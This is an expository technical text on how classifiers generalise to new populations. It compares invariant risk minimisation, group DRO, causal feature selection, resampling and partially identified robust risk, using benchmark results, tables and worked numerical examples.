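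Some earlier researchers didn't report how they chose among versions of a model, so readers couldn't rule out that the test data had influenced the choice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for every method and picked the best in three ways. The first used held-out cases from the training environments. The second left out one training environment at a time, much as Rothenhäusler and colleagues choose γ. The third used labelled cases from the hidden environment, which a developer wouldn't normally have. They repeated the study three times and trained 58,000 models.

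The table shows average accuracy for ordinary training and three alternatives. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to learn internal features for which the same final classifier is best in every training environment. CORAL pushes a network's internal features to have the same correlations in every environment.

| | Chosen on held-out training cases | Chosen on left-out environments | Chosen on the hidden environment |
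|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| Group DRO | 64.8% | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point. Their table shows one exception, CORAL, which leads by 1.8 points when models are selected using left-out environments. But they report that none of the improvements was statistically significant, and most methods did slightly worse than ordinary training under the first selection rule.

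Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised the average accuracy of ordinary training by 3.7 points. Using labelled data from the hidden environment only to choose between versions of the model raised it by about 2 points, a larger gain than any robust method achieved without such data.

The results on the coloured digits fit this view less well. Colour is an unstable feature in this dataset because its relation to the label reverses in one environment. When classifiers were selected using labelled cases from the hidden environment, IRM was right 67.7% of the time and ordinary training 57.8%. When they were selected using held-out training cases, the figures were 52.0% and 51.5%. IRM could evidently produce a classifier that relied less on colour, but colour was a good guide to the label in the held-out training cases, so selecting on them did not favour that classifier.

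Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz doubted that most of the datasets were realistic. They remarked that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of cartoons. They also warned that ordinary training relies on its own untestable assumption that new cases follow the same distribution as old ones.

### Later comparisons, and shifts too mild to matter

The near tie has held up in later studies. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) cites several in which robust methods did not consistently beat ordinary training under fair selection. The exception it mentions is averaging a network's weights over several points in its training, which improved accuracy by a large margin. This counts little against ordinary training, since the averaged networks can all come from one ordinary training run.

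According to Vuong and colleagues, the robust methods perform worse than hoped because the theory behind them assumes many diverse training environments, and real datasets contain only a few. With so few, forcing a model's internal features to look alike across environments may also remove information about the label.

They also prove a result that supports collecting broader data. In their model, an image combines causal factors, such as the shape of a bird, with environmental ones, such as the background. Once the shape is known, the background provides no further information about the species. If the training environments together cover every combination of shape and background, a classifier that is optimal in each training environment is also optimal in every new environment. The two-feature example doesn't fit this model, because X2 provides information about the label that X1 doesn't.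 Adding more combinations of X1 and X2 to the training data would therefore not stop a classifier from using X2.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, agree that ordinary training frequently outperforms causal methods on realistic benchmarks. Their reasons are that the training data usually isn't enough to identify the invariant features, and that those features may be weak predictors in the particular population a benchmark tests.

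The second reason suggests a criticism of the benchmarks. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) point out that a small shift may not be enough to cancel the advantage of an unstable feature, and they cite work by Salaudeen and colleagues on benchmarks in which an unstable relation reverses. A benchmark of populations with q between 82% and 95% would always rank the X2 rule above the X1 rule. It would give good evidence about such populations but none about a population with q = 10%.

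### Sixteen tasks with and without the causal features

Image benchmarks can compare training methods, but they can't test whether causal features are the right ones to use, because nobody can list the causal features of a photograph. Tables of personal data have named columns, so Nastl and Hardt (2024) could test this directly in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* They used 16 classification tasks, several based on US census data, from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task had separate environments for training and testing.

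The researchers sorted the features using the existing literature. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and the label is unlikely to affect it. The "arguably causal" group also included features that plausibly affect the label, even if the label might affect them too. Features that the label almost certainly affects were classed as anti-causal.

In the diabetes task, where the environments are racial groups, the causal features were education, sex, marital status and past smoking. Obesity was arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal. The next table shows how much shorter the causal lists were in five of the tasks.

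| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |
| Childhood lead exposure | 7 | 6 | 5 |

For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt tuned a range of ordinary and robust methods and selected models by their accuracy on held-out data from the training environment. In all 16 tasks, models using all the features were the most accurate in both the training and the new environments, up to statistical error. Models using the arguably causal features came second, and those using the causal features came last.

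A less accurate model might still be more stable, so they also measured how far accuracy fell in the new environment. In seven tasks it fell significantly less with all the features than with only the causal ones. It fell less with the causal features only in hospital mortality, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everybody. Models with causal features made essentially this same constant prediction in seven of the 16 tasks, which suggests that the strict lists left out too much information to be useful.

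Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks that had them, which is harder to reconcile with using only direct causes. The result agrees with stable blanket theory, which keeps the effects of the label that work the same way in every environment. IRM and four related methods never improved on an ordinary model with the arguably causal features in the eight tasks where they could be tested.

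Nastl and Hardt don't think these results refute the theorems about causal features, and their simulations confirm that such features perform better after a strong enough shift. They dispute that the theorems' assumptions hold in tabular datasets like these, and they place the burden of proof on researchers who recommend causal methods.

They also offer a reason why using everything might work. If the environments contain the same cases in different proportions, the best classifier in one is also the best in the others. This requires the difference in proportions to depend only on the features, as in covariate shift. A change in q also alters only the proportions, but it can reverse the best classifier because it makes some combinations of features and label more common than others.

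### Were those the right features?

Machlanski and colleagues object that the experiment didn't test the theory. In the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models, they looked at how much each feature's relation to the label changed between environments. It changed the most for many of the features listed as causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, and little or not at all for many non-causal features. Either the lists were wrong or hidden variables affected both the features and the label, and in both cases the listed features weren't invariant.

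Their simulation shows how large a shift would have to be for causal features to win. The label is

y = ax + s × (b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a set of non-causal features, and s is 1 in the training data. If the features in r are independent of x and of one another and have variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1, the mean squared errors in a new environment are

all features: 1 + (1 − s)² |b|²
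causal feature only: 1 + s² |b|²

The causal predictor is better only if s is below one half, meaning the unstable relation loses more than half its strength. Machlanski and colleagues tested s = 1, where the predictor using all features did better, and s = −1, where the predictor using only the causal feature did better. Strictly speaking, the equation makes r a cause of y whose effect varies, so the simulation compares stable and unstable relations rather than causal and non-causal ones.

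The robustness checks by Nastl and Hardt address part of the objection. They drew 500 random subsets of features for each task, and in all but one task, no subset did significantly better than the full set. This test doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about causes. It is nearly exhaustive for childhood lead exposure, where seven features allow only 127 subsets, but it provides little evidence about the hospital tasks, which have 7,491 features.

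The exception was predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. Accuracy in the new environment improved when the model's inputs left out which skill the question tested, although the skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer.

The reply is therefore more useful as a defence of the theory than as guidance for a developer. Machlanski and colleagues could see which features had changed because they had labelled data from the new environments. A developer who had only an expert's list of causes would have done worse than one who used every feature.

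Hidden variables may explain why extra features help. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, study a hidden variable that affects both the features and the label and is distributed differently in each environment. In the earlier vitamin example, this variable is income. The size of a person's home does not directly affect vitamin intake or fitness, but it can improve the prediction because it indicates income.

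In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the label rose with the observed feature in every environment, but ordinary regression on the pooled data fitted a line that sloped downward. IRM and group DRO made similar errors. Adding the feature's average and spread in each environment as inputs to the regression recovered the upward slope, and adding a feature related to the hidden variable improved predictions further. In this case ordinary training needed more information about the environment, which invariant methods try to discard. For the extra feature to help in a new population, it must indicate the hidden variable in the same way there.

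### What a few labels can do

Kostin and colleagues ask whether causal knowledge helps a developer who has only a few labels from the new population. They study linear regression with squared error, plenty of training data, and n labelled cases from the new population. The developer has several candidate predictors, each fitted to the training data with a different subset of the features. Causal knowledge helps by ruling out subsets that can't be invariant, which leaves fewer candidates.

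What matters is the risk gap, the difference in risk between the best candidate and the others in the new population. The labels suffice to benefit from the best candidate if

risk gap > constant × log(number of candidates)/n

The procedure that achieves this splits the labelled cases in two. It fits a fresh model to the first half and discards the candidates whose predictions differ too much from that model's. It then uses the second half to form a weighted combination of the remaining candidates, discards those far from the combination, and repeats. If no candidate survives the first step, it uses the fresh model, so poor candidates can't make the result much worse than training on the new labels alone.

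Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new cases can make the gap much larger, on the order of √(log(number of candidates)/n), where n is the number of labels. With two candidates and 100 labels, the gap is about 0.083 instead of 0.007, ignoring constants.

Kostin and colleagues also prove that, with two candidates, if n is below a constant divided by the gap, every method has a fixed chance of losing at least an eighth of the gap in some populations. It is not known whether the logarithm is necessary with more than two candidates.

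Their example of skin cancer makes the condition concrete. Let X1 be genetic predisposition, X2 sun exposure, and X3 and X4 two symptoms. Severity Y and the symptoms follow

Y = X1 + X2 + noise
X3 = Y + noise
X4 = Y + noise

where every noise term has variance 1. In the new population, X1, X2 and X3 each shift by t. The first candidate uses X1, X2 and X4, which is an invariant set, and has a risk of 0.5 whatever t is. The second uses all four features and predicts (X1 + X2 + X3 + X4)/3. The shift in X3 moves this prediction by t/3 without changing Y, so the risk is 1/3 + t²/9. The shifts in X1 and X2 do no harm, because they move the prediction and Y by the same amount.

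| Shift t | Risk with all features | Risk of invariant set | Gap | 1/gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.5 | 0.056 | 18 |
| 1.25 | 0.507 | 0.5 | 0.007 | 144 |
| 1.5 | 0.583 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 12 |
| 3 | 1.333 | 0.5 | 0.833 | 1.2 |

Suppose the developer has ten labelled cases. Then log(2)/10 is about 0.07. At t = 3 the gap is twelve times this number, so ten labels should be enough to show that dropping X3 is better. At t = 1.25 the gap is only a tenth of this number, and no method can reliably tell from ten labels which candidate is better. But choosing the wrong one would add only 0.007 to the risk.

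A developer who knows nothing about the causal graph has to consider all 16 subsets of the four features, which makes the threshold four times as high. In simulations with only four labelled cases and a medium shift, the procedure did worse than the invariant predictor, and the gap tended to grow with the number of candidates. The gap was much smaller with eight labelled cases.

These figures indicate only the scale, because the constants are unknown. The guarantee also requires a minimum number of labels, which grows with the number of features. In addition, the best candidate must be close to the best possible predictor, relative to the gap or the threshold.

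The candidates become unnecessary here once a few new cases are labeled. A regression fitted to about 16 of them would match the invariant predictor's risk of 0.5, according to the standard formula for least squares with normally distributed features. The number of cases needed rises roughly in proportion to the number of features, so with hundreds of features the old data would remain useful for much longer. Hospitals make the same comparison when deciding whether data from elsewhere still add anything to their own.

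### Choosing which cases to label

If labels are expensive, a developer can use active learning, which means choosing the cases to label instead of drawing them at random. The usual rule is to label the cases about which the current classifier is least certain. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, explain why this rule can fail when the classifier relies on an unstable feature. A classifier that has learned to recognise waterbirds by the water behind them classifies a waterbird on land as a land bird with high confidence, so the rule never selects the image whose label would correct the error.

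The two-feature example has the same problem. If q falls to 10%, the classifier trained at q = 90% is confidently wrong in most cases where the features agree. The usual rule would instead select for labeling the cases where the features disagree, because the classifier is less certain about those.

Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues propose choosing sources of data before choosing individual cases. A source is anything recorded about where a case came from, such as the camera or the country. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is highest for a 50% forecast and zero for a certain one, and average it over each source's unlabelled cases. They then request labels from the sources with the highest averages. Labelling equally from every source would be less efficient, because two sources may contain the same population. In their example, photographs from Portugal and Spain may show much the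 same birds, while those from Iceland show different ones.

This works well in the two-feature example. The average entropy of the classifier's forecasts is 0.25 in the old population and 0.49 in the new one, with q = 10%, because the features disagree much more often there. The developer could therefore identify the new population as the place to collect labels without having any labels from it. In experiments by Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues, choosing by source gave higher accuracy in the worst group than the usual methods of active learning.

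But the score depends only on the features, so it misses a population in which the same features go with different labels. If one hospital adopted a new definition of sepsis, its patients' measurements and the classifier's confidence would stay the same. Nothing would then prompt the method to request new labels from that hospital, even though the old ones would be out of date.

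## Whether training data show which features are invariant

A developer can detect a change in the definition of sepsis only by comparing labelled cases from different hospitals or years. The same comparison can reveal unstable features before a classifier goes into use. If X2 agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training population and 80% in another, the data show that its relation to the label varies. If the rate is 90% in both, X2 looks as stable as X1, and no method can determine from these data which feature will fail later.

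Finding the stable blanket requires a causal graph. A developer without one has to search for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment, and then assume this relation will stay the same elsewhere.

### Testing every set of features

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) run a statistical test on each set of features to check whether the label has the same distribution given those features in every environment. They discard the sets that fail and report only the features that appear in every remaining set.

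In the pneumonia example, older patients make up 30% of one hospital's patients and 60% of another's, and only the second hospital uses portable X-ray machines for every patient.

| Features in the set | Share of patients with pneumonia, given the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% in one hospital, 22% in the other | Rejected |
| Age | 10% of younger and 30% of older patients in both | Kept |
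| Machine | Differs between hospitals | Rejected |
| Age and machine | Differs between hospitals | Rejected |

Only one set remains, so the method reports age as a cause of pneumonia.

If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5% of the time, the method reports only direct causes with a probability of at least 95%. The full set of direct causes is invariant, so it passes its test at least 95% of the time. Whenever it passes, every feature common to all the passing sets is a direct cause. Testing more sets doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it depends only on this one test. The proof assumes that no intervention acts on the label itself and that no hidden variable affects both the label and its causes.

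The method often returns no features. If both hospitals had the same age mix, 16% of patients would have pneumonia in each, so the empty set would pass and no feature would be common to all remaining sets. The same happens in the two-feature example, where the base rate is always one half, however much q varies. That result is correct, since X1 is an effect of the label and not a cause, but it doesn't help build a classifier. Even a non-empty result may include only some of the causes, and the label's distribution given those causes alone can still vary between hospitals.

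Peters and colleagues also prove which kinds of variation are enough to find every direct cause in a linear model with normally distributed noise. It is enough to have a separate environment for each feature, where an intervention changes only that feature, or a single second environment that disturbs all the features at once by random amounts. In some graphs, one intervention is enough if it acts on the cause downstream of all the others. An intervention on an effect of the label, such as the choice of X-ray machine, only shows that this feature isn't a cause.

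With 20 features, there are more than a million sets to test. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the sets or first discarding features that ordinary regression doesn't use. Neither remedy works for photographs, because individual pixels aren't meaningful causes.

### Learning the features and the classifier together

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, therefore search for new features instead of choosing among given ones. A function Φ, the representation, turns the raw input into features, such as the shape of an animal in a photo. A classifier w then predicts the label from them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) has an objective with two levels:

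minimise, over Φ and w, the sum of R_e(w applied to Φ) over the training environments e

subject to: in every e, no other classifier applied to Φ has a lower risk than w

The constraint contains a separate minimisation for each environment. For squared error and log loss, it requires the average label given Φ to be the same in every training environment.

Suppose the two-feature example has training populations with q = 90% and q = 80%. The table shows the chance that Y = 1 for four representations.

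| Representation | q = 90% | q = 80% | Satisfies the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features (case X1 = 0, X2 = 1) | 69% | 50% | No |
| X2 (case X2 = 1) | 90% | 80% | No |
| X1 (case X1 = 1) | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| Neither feature | 50% | 50% | Yes |

X1 predicts better than the empty representation, so the objective selects X1. Invariant causal prediction, by contrast, would have selected no features, because the empty representation is also invariant. Group DRO would choose the best classifier for q = 80%, which still uses X2.

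Solving the inner problems again after every change to Φ is impractical, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. They treat the whole predictor f as the representation and minimise

sum over e of: R_e(f) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × f) at w = 1)²

where w is now a single number that multiplies every prediction. A slope of zero means that scaling all the predictions up or down by a common factor wouldn't reduce the risk in that environment.

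The practical version is weaker than the original in two ways. Its penalty, weighted by λ, discourages violations but doesn't forbid them. The penalty also compares f only with rescaled copies of itself, while the original constraint compares w with every other classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the narrower comparison is enough for linear predictors, because the slope is zero in every environment exactly when some linear representation has the same best linear classifier in all of them. They leave open whether a nonlinear predictor could have zero penalty and low risk without being invariant.

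Arjovsky and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on images of handwritten digits, coloured red or green. The shape of the digit agreed with the label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour agreed with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. A network trained in the ordinary way was 87.4% accurate in the training environments and 17.1% accurate in the test environment. A network trained with IRM was 70.8% and 66.9% accurate, and one that saw only grey images reached 73.0% in the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz later compared IRM with other methods and found that it had a clear advantage on coloured digits only when they used labels from the test environment to choose its settings.

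### When the penalty fails to detect an unstable feature

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) answers the open question with an example that has two binary features, like X1 and X2. The failure is easiest to see with squared error and labels coded as −1 and +1, where a forecast of 0 means a 50% chance. The slope is then zero if the average of f² equals the average of f × Y.

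Among predictors that treat the two labels symmetrically, only two have a zero slope in both training populations when X1 is right 80% of the time. One always forecasts 0 and the other uses X1 alone, so the penalty works as intended. When X1 is right 90% of the time, two more predictors have a zero slope in both populations. One of these forecasts 0.956 in the direction of both features when they match, and 0.294 in the direction of X1 when they don't. The table compares these forecasts with the correct ones.

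| | Forecast | Correct forecast, q = 90% | Correct forecast, q = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features match | 0.956 | 0.976 | 0.946 |
| Features differ | 0.294 | 0 | 0.385 |

At q = 90%, the predictor is slightly underconfident when the features match and overconfident when they differ. Scaling all the forecasts up would reduce the first error and increase the second, and at the current scale the two effects cancel. At q = 80%, both errors have the opposite sign and cancel again. The penalty is therefore zero, even though every forecast is wrong in both populations.

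This predictor also has a lower training error than the X1 rule, so the practical objective prefers it however large λ is. These are the mean squared errors, with ordinary training fitted to equal amounts of data from the two training populations:

| Predictor | q = 90% | q = 80% | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 alone | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Zero penalty, uses X2 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| Ordinary training | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.85 |

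The penalty can even increase error. If the training populations had q = 80% and q = 75%, it would select the same predictor, with an error of 0.76 at q = 10%, compared with 0.61 for ordinary training.

The extra solutions exist only if X1 is right at least 85.4% of the time, so this failure requires an accurate invariant feature. In the coloured digits, shape is right only 75% of the time, so that experiment was probably a poor test for this problem, although it used a different loss, whose threshold may differ. The original two-level objective doesn't have this flaw, because a classifier that could change each forecast separately would do better in both populations.

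Risk extrapolation (Krueger and colleagues, 2021) penalises differences in risk between environments by adding a multiple of the variance of the risks to the usual training loss. In the two-feature example this removes X2, because the risk of any sensible predictor that uses X2 changes with q. The penalty can also discourage a good invariant predictor. In the pneumonia example, age is invariant, but forecasts based on it have a higher risk in the hospital with more older patients. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) found that on coloured digits risk extrapolation raised accuracy in the new environment from 17.0% to 54.8%, while IRM reached 59.9%. On Waterbirds, both methods did worse than ordinary training in the worst group.

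### How many environments are enough

Even the exact IRM objective can select unstable features if there are few training environments. Suppose two laboratory scores are unstable. In the first hospital, ill patients average 2 on the first score and 1 on the second. In the second hospital, they average 1 and 2. Healthy patients average the negatives of these values, half of all patients are ill, and the noise is the same everywhere.

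The sum of the two scores then averages 3 for ill patients and −3 for healthy ones in both hospitals. Patients with the same sum have the same chance of illness in either hospital, so the sum satisfies the constraint. In a new hospital where ill patients average −1 on both scores, a classifier based on the sum would be wrong more often than right. Data from a third training hospital, where ill patients average 1 on both scores, would have revealed the problem, because the sum averages only 2 for ill patients there. No other informative weighting of the scores gives the same average in all three hospitals.

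*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, in general, for a linear model of this type, IRM reliably finds the invariant predictor only if there are more training environments than unstable features. Otherwise, a predictor that uses some combination of unstable features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower risk than the invariant predictor.

The linear guarantee by Arjovsky and colleagues requires more than d − r + d/r environments, where d is the number of observed features and r is the number of independent combinations of them that the representation keeps. With d = 10 and r = 5, that means more than 7 environments. They call this requirement pessimistic, and in their simulations with 10 invariant features, 10 unstable ones and three environments, IRM came much closer to the correct weights than ordinary training in most set-ups. But chest X-rays can differ between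 hospitals in a great many ways, and the network studied by Zech and colleagues had only two training hospitals.

The nonlinear case is worse, because a flexible classifier can follow different rules for different inputs. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* constructs a classifier that uses only invariant features for inputs like those in the training data and behaves like an ordinarily trained classifier for all others. Its IRM penalty is close to zero because hardly any training cases fall in the second group. If the unstable features in a new population are far enough from their training values, nearly all cases fall in that group. The classifier then makes about the same errors as an ordinarily trained one, so IRM offers no protection in the distant populations developers wanted it for.

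More generally, Vuong and colleagues state that a few training environments aren't enough to verify the conditions under which a classifier is sure to work in every new environment. A developer can check some necessary conditions, such as whether the classifier is the best possible one in each training environment, but a classifier that passes these checks may still fail in a new environment.

When the causes are hidden, as with photographs, there may be no unique set of invariant features. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, assume that the input is a reversible transformation of the hidden causes of Y. If the intervention set includes every possible setting of those causes, exactly one predictor has the smallest worst-case squared error. The causes remain unidentified, because any reversible recoding of them leads to the same predictions.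 A developer who only needs a robust classifier can accept this, but she can't tell a hospital which causes the classifier relies on.

### Testing for the wrong kind of invariance

Invariant causal prediction and IRM both look for features such that the label's distribution or average, given those features, is stable across environments. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) shows that this isn't always the right condition. One of its examples is a system that nurses in 11 clinics in Thailand used to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops affected the images differently across clinics, so a classifier should ignore them and look for damaged blood vessels.

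If the disease is more common in one clinic, however, the same damage implies a higher chance of disease there, and IRM would reject the feature the developer wants. Here the label comes before the feature, as it does in film reviews, so the right condition is that the feature has the same distribution in every clinic among patients with the same label. IRM's condition is right if the features cause the disease. A developer therefore has to know something about the direction of causation before deciding what to test.

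When developers combine texts from several sources, base rates often differ widely between the sources. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when the link between source and label later changes, which it calls provenance shift. For example, a site might at first contribute notes only from patients whom staff suspected of drug abuse, and later send notes from all its patients.

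Their toolkit creates such shifts by resampling real texts. In the training data, 20% of the texts from one source and 80% of those from the other had the label, and in the test data these shares were reversed. In both sets, half the texts had the label and half came from each source. Tan and colleagues compared ordinary training with two kinds of resampling and 15 other methods. For each method, they tried 16 random settings and repeated the best setting five times. The table shows test accuracy in the worst group.

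| Method | Drug abuse in clinical notes | Mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| IRM | 85% | 40% | 51% | 59% |
| Group DRO | 84% | 36% | 50% | 57% |
| Rare combinations shown more often | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Common combinations cut down | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

The two kinds of resampling, which remove the link between source and label from the training data, did best on average.

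The difference in base rates may explain part of IRM's poor result. Suppose that in both sources a phrase is four times as common in texts with the label as in texts without it. A text containing the phrase then has a 50% chance of having the label in the first source and a 94% chance in the second, so the phrase violates IRM's condition even though it is a reliable sign of the label in both. In balanced data, the chance is 80% in both sources.

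On Tan and colleagues' three datasets, resampling texts from known sources to break the link between source and label worked better than trying to learn invariant features from the unbalanced data. However, they tested only two sources at a time, binary labels, and one strength and direction of that link in training. Resampling also becomes difficult when there are hundreds of sources, some with few texts.

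### Pairs that differ only in what to ignore

A method can also learn which features are unstable from pairs of inputs that differ only in what the classifier should ignore, such as the same bird in front of land and in front of water. Bai and colleagues use a pretrained image network to turn each picture into a list of 512 numbers, then subtract one list in each pair from the other. If the pairs differed only in the unstable features, X2, every difference would lie in the direction of X2. Their method finds the few directions in which the pairs differ most, removes them from all the data and trains a classifier on what remains.

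An older approach penalises a classifier for giving different predictions to the two members of a pair. Real pairs also differ slightly in features that should affect the prediction, so the penalty discourages the classifier from using those too. Removing only the main directions in which pairs differ avoids much of this problem.

Bai and colleagues bound the method's risk in a new environment, assuming that the remaining features are invariant. The part of the bound that comes from estimating the unstable directions shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of pairs, so quadrupling the pairs halves it. This part grows with the noise in the pairs, relative to the strength of the unstable direction that appears most weakly in them. If too few directions are removed, the classifier can still use an unstable one.

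The next table shows accuracy in the reversed environment for coloured digits, with 256 pairs, and in the worst group for Waterbirds, with 240.

| Method | Coloured digits | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Ordinary training, different predictions penalised | 57.2% | 66.8% |
| Ordinary training, directions removed | 67.9% | 70.1% |
| IRM | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| IRM, directions removed | 70.3% | 78.8% |
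| Group DRO | 30.9% | 79.8% |
| Group DRO, directions removed | 68.0% | 81.9% |

The improvement is small where group DRO already had the right groups, as on Waterbirds. Bai and colleagues also used extra information besides the pairs when they chose the settings, namely group labels for Waterbirds and held-out colour environments for the digits.

A third experiment shows that the pairs must cover every unstable feature. In UrbanCars, both the background and a second object are linked to the type of car. With 256 pairs that differed only in background, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.4% to 56.7%. But when the link with the second object changed, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 68.4%, presumably because the classifier now relied more on that object. When half the pairs differed only in background and half only in the second object, worst-group accuracy was 71.9%.

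### Variation that makes invariance learnable

A hospital could produce similar pairs by imaging some patients with both a fixed and a portable machine. These pairs would show directly how the machine affects an image, which data from many more hospitals with the same imaging practice could not. For the same reason, adding another hospital to the training data helps if the unstable relations differ there in a new way. Ideally, its base rate is also similar, or the developer can balance the labels. To identify direct causes, the developer also needs environments in which those causes vary.

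Developers with data from one hospital sometimes try to create environments by splitting the data. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that random halves are useless for this because both have the same distribution. Peters and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds when developers split by a variable that the label doesn't influence, such as the year of admission. Splitting by an effect of the label can destroy the invariance. For example, if a developer separated patients X-rayed with a portable machine from the rest, pneumonia would be more common at every age in the first group, so age would not appear to be an invariant feature.

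Merging similar hospitals into one environment gives each test more data but hides differences between them that could have exposed an unstable feature. With only a few distinct environments, several sets of features usually remain possible, and the training data don't show which will stay invariant in the next population.

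## What can be guaranteed when the possible shifts are only partly known

Suppose the two-feature example has a third feature, X3, which agrees with the label 85% of the time in every training population and is independent of the other features given the label. The developer has dropped X2 because its agreement rate varied between populations, and she knows that X1 will keep agreeing with the label 80% of the time. The data are consistent with X3 being invariant but don't establish that it is.

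A rule that follows X3 has an error of 15%, compared with 20% for the X1 rule. If X3's agreement rate falls to 50% in a new population, the X3 rule's error rises to 50%. Dropping X3 therefore raises the error by 5 percentage points if X3 stays reliable, and keeping it raises the error by 30 points if X3 becomes useless. Using both features doesn't avoid the choice, because in the training populations the best guess follows X3 whenever the two disagree.

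The training data can't settle the matter, because two different structural causal models produce exactly the same data:

Model A: X3 = a fair coin toss; Y = X3, flipped with probability 0.15
Model B: Y = a fair coin toss; X3 = Y, flipped with probability 0.15

In both models, X1 is Y flipped with probability 0.2. Suppose that something in a new population sets X3 by a coin toss. This changes nothing in model A, because X3 was already a coin toss and Y still depends on it in the same way. In model B, it makes X3 independent of Y.

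| Rule | Error in training | Error in the new population, model A | Error in the new population, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow X3 | 15% | 15% | 50% |
| Follow X1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

More cases from the same populations wouldn't distinguish the two models, because each combination of features and label has the same probability under both. The data therefore only partially identify the X3 rule's error in the new population, narrowing it to two possible values. A developer who wants a guarantee has to assume the worse of the two, and so prefers X1.

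### Seen and unseen directions

*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) derives the best possible guarantee of this kind for linear regression. It uses the linear shift model behind anchor regression, but assumes that no shift acts directly on the label or on hidden variables. One training population is the reference, and the others differ from it only by their shifts.

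The vitamin example can illustrate what can be learned from the data in this model. Let U be a person's daily vitamin dose, V her coffee consumption and Y her fitness. Suppose that in the reference population U and V are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, and that the best linear prediction of Y is 2U + V, with a mean squared error of 1.

A second training population takes one more unit of vitamins on average, drinks the same amount of coffee, and is one unit fitter. Only the vitamin dose shifted, so the causal effect of vitamins must be 1. The remaining 1 of the coefficient of 2 comes from hidden variables such as income.

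No such comparison exists for coffee, because average consumption and its spread are the same in every training population. Coffee's coefficient of 1 is the sum of a causal effect and a hidden link. The training data are equally consistent with coffee raising fitness by 1 with no hidden link, doing nothing while fitter people drink more of it, or lowering fitness by 2 with a hidden link of 3.

Kostin and colleagues call the vitamin dose a seen direction and coffee an unseen one. A direction is a weighted combination of features, and it is seen if the training populations differ along it in mean or variance. If the second population had also drunk one more unit of coffee, the only seen direction would be the sum of the two features, and we could estimate the sum of the two effects from the data but neither effect separately. If only the means shift, each population besides the reference adds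 at most one seen direction. With hundreds of features and a handful of hospitals, most directions are therefore unseen.

### The three parts of the worst-case robust risk

A predictor's worst-case risk depends on the causal model, so it can differ between models that fit the data equally well. Kostin and colleagues therefore define the worst-case robust risk as the largest risk over all permitted shifts and all models that fit the data.

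The developer has to supply three numbers. The first, γ, limits how large shifts in seen directions may be, as in anchor regression. The second, γ', does the same for unseen directions. The third, C, limits how strong the causal effects can be, because without it the worst case would be infinite. In the example, suppose C allows coffee to have any effect between −2 and 2. For a predictor aU + bV, the worst-case robust risk is then

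1 + (a − 2)² + (b − 1)² + γ(a − 1)² + γ'(2 + |b|)²

where γ and γ' are the largest mean squares of the shifts in vitamins and coffee.

The first three terms are the risk in the reference population, which is lowest at a = 2 and b = 1. The data determine this risk completely, whatever the causal effects are.

The term with γ is the penalty for seen directions. A shift in vitamin dose moves fitness by 1 per unit and the prediction by *a* per unit, so it adds to the error only if *a* differs from 1. The developer can make this term zero by using the causal coefficient, *a* = 1. With no shift in coffee, the best predictor's worst-case risk therefore levels off as γ grows. It is 1.5 at γ = 1, 1.9 at γ = 9 and 1.99 at γ = 99, and it never exceeds 2.

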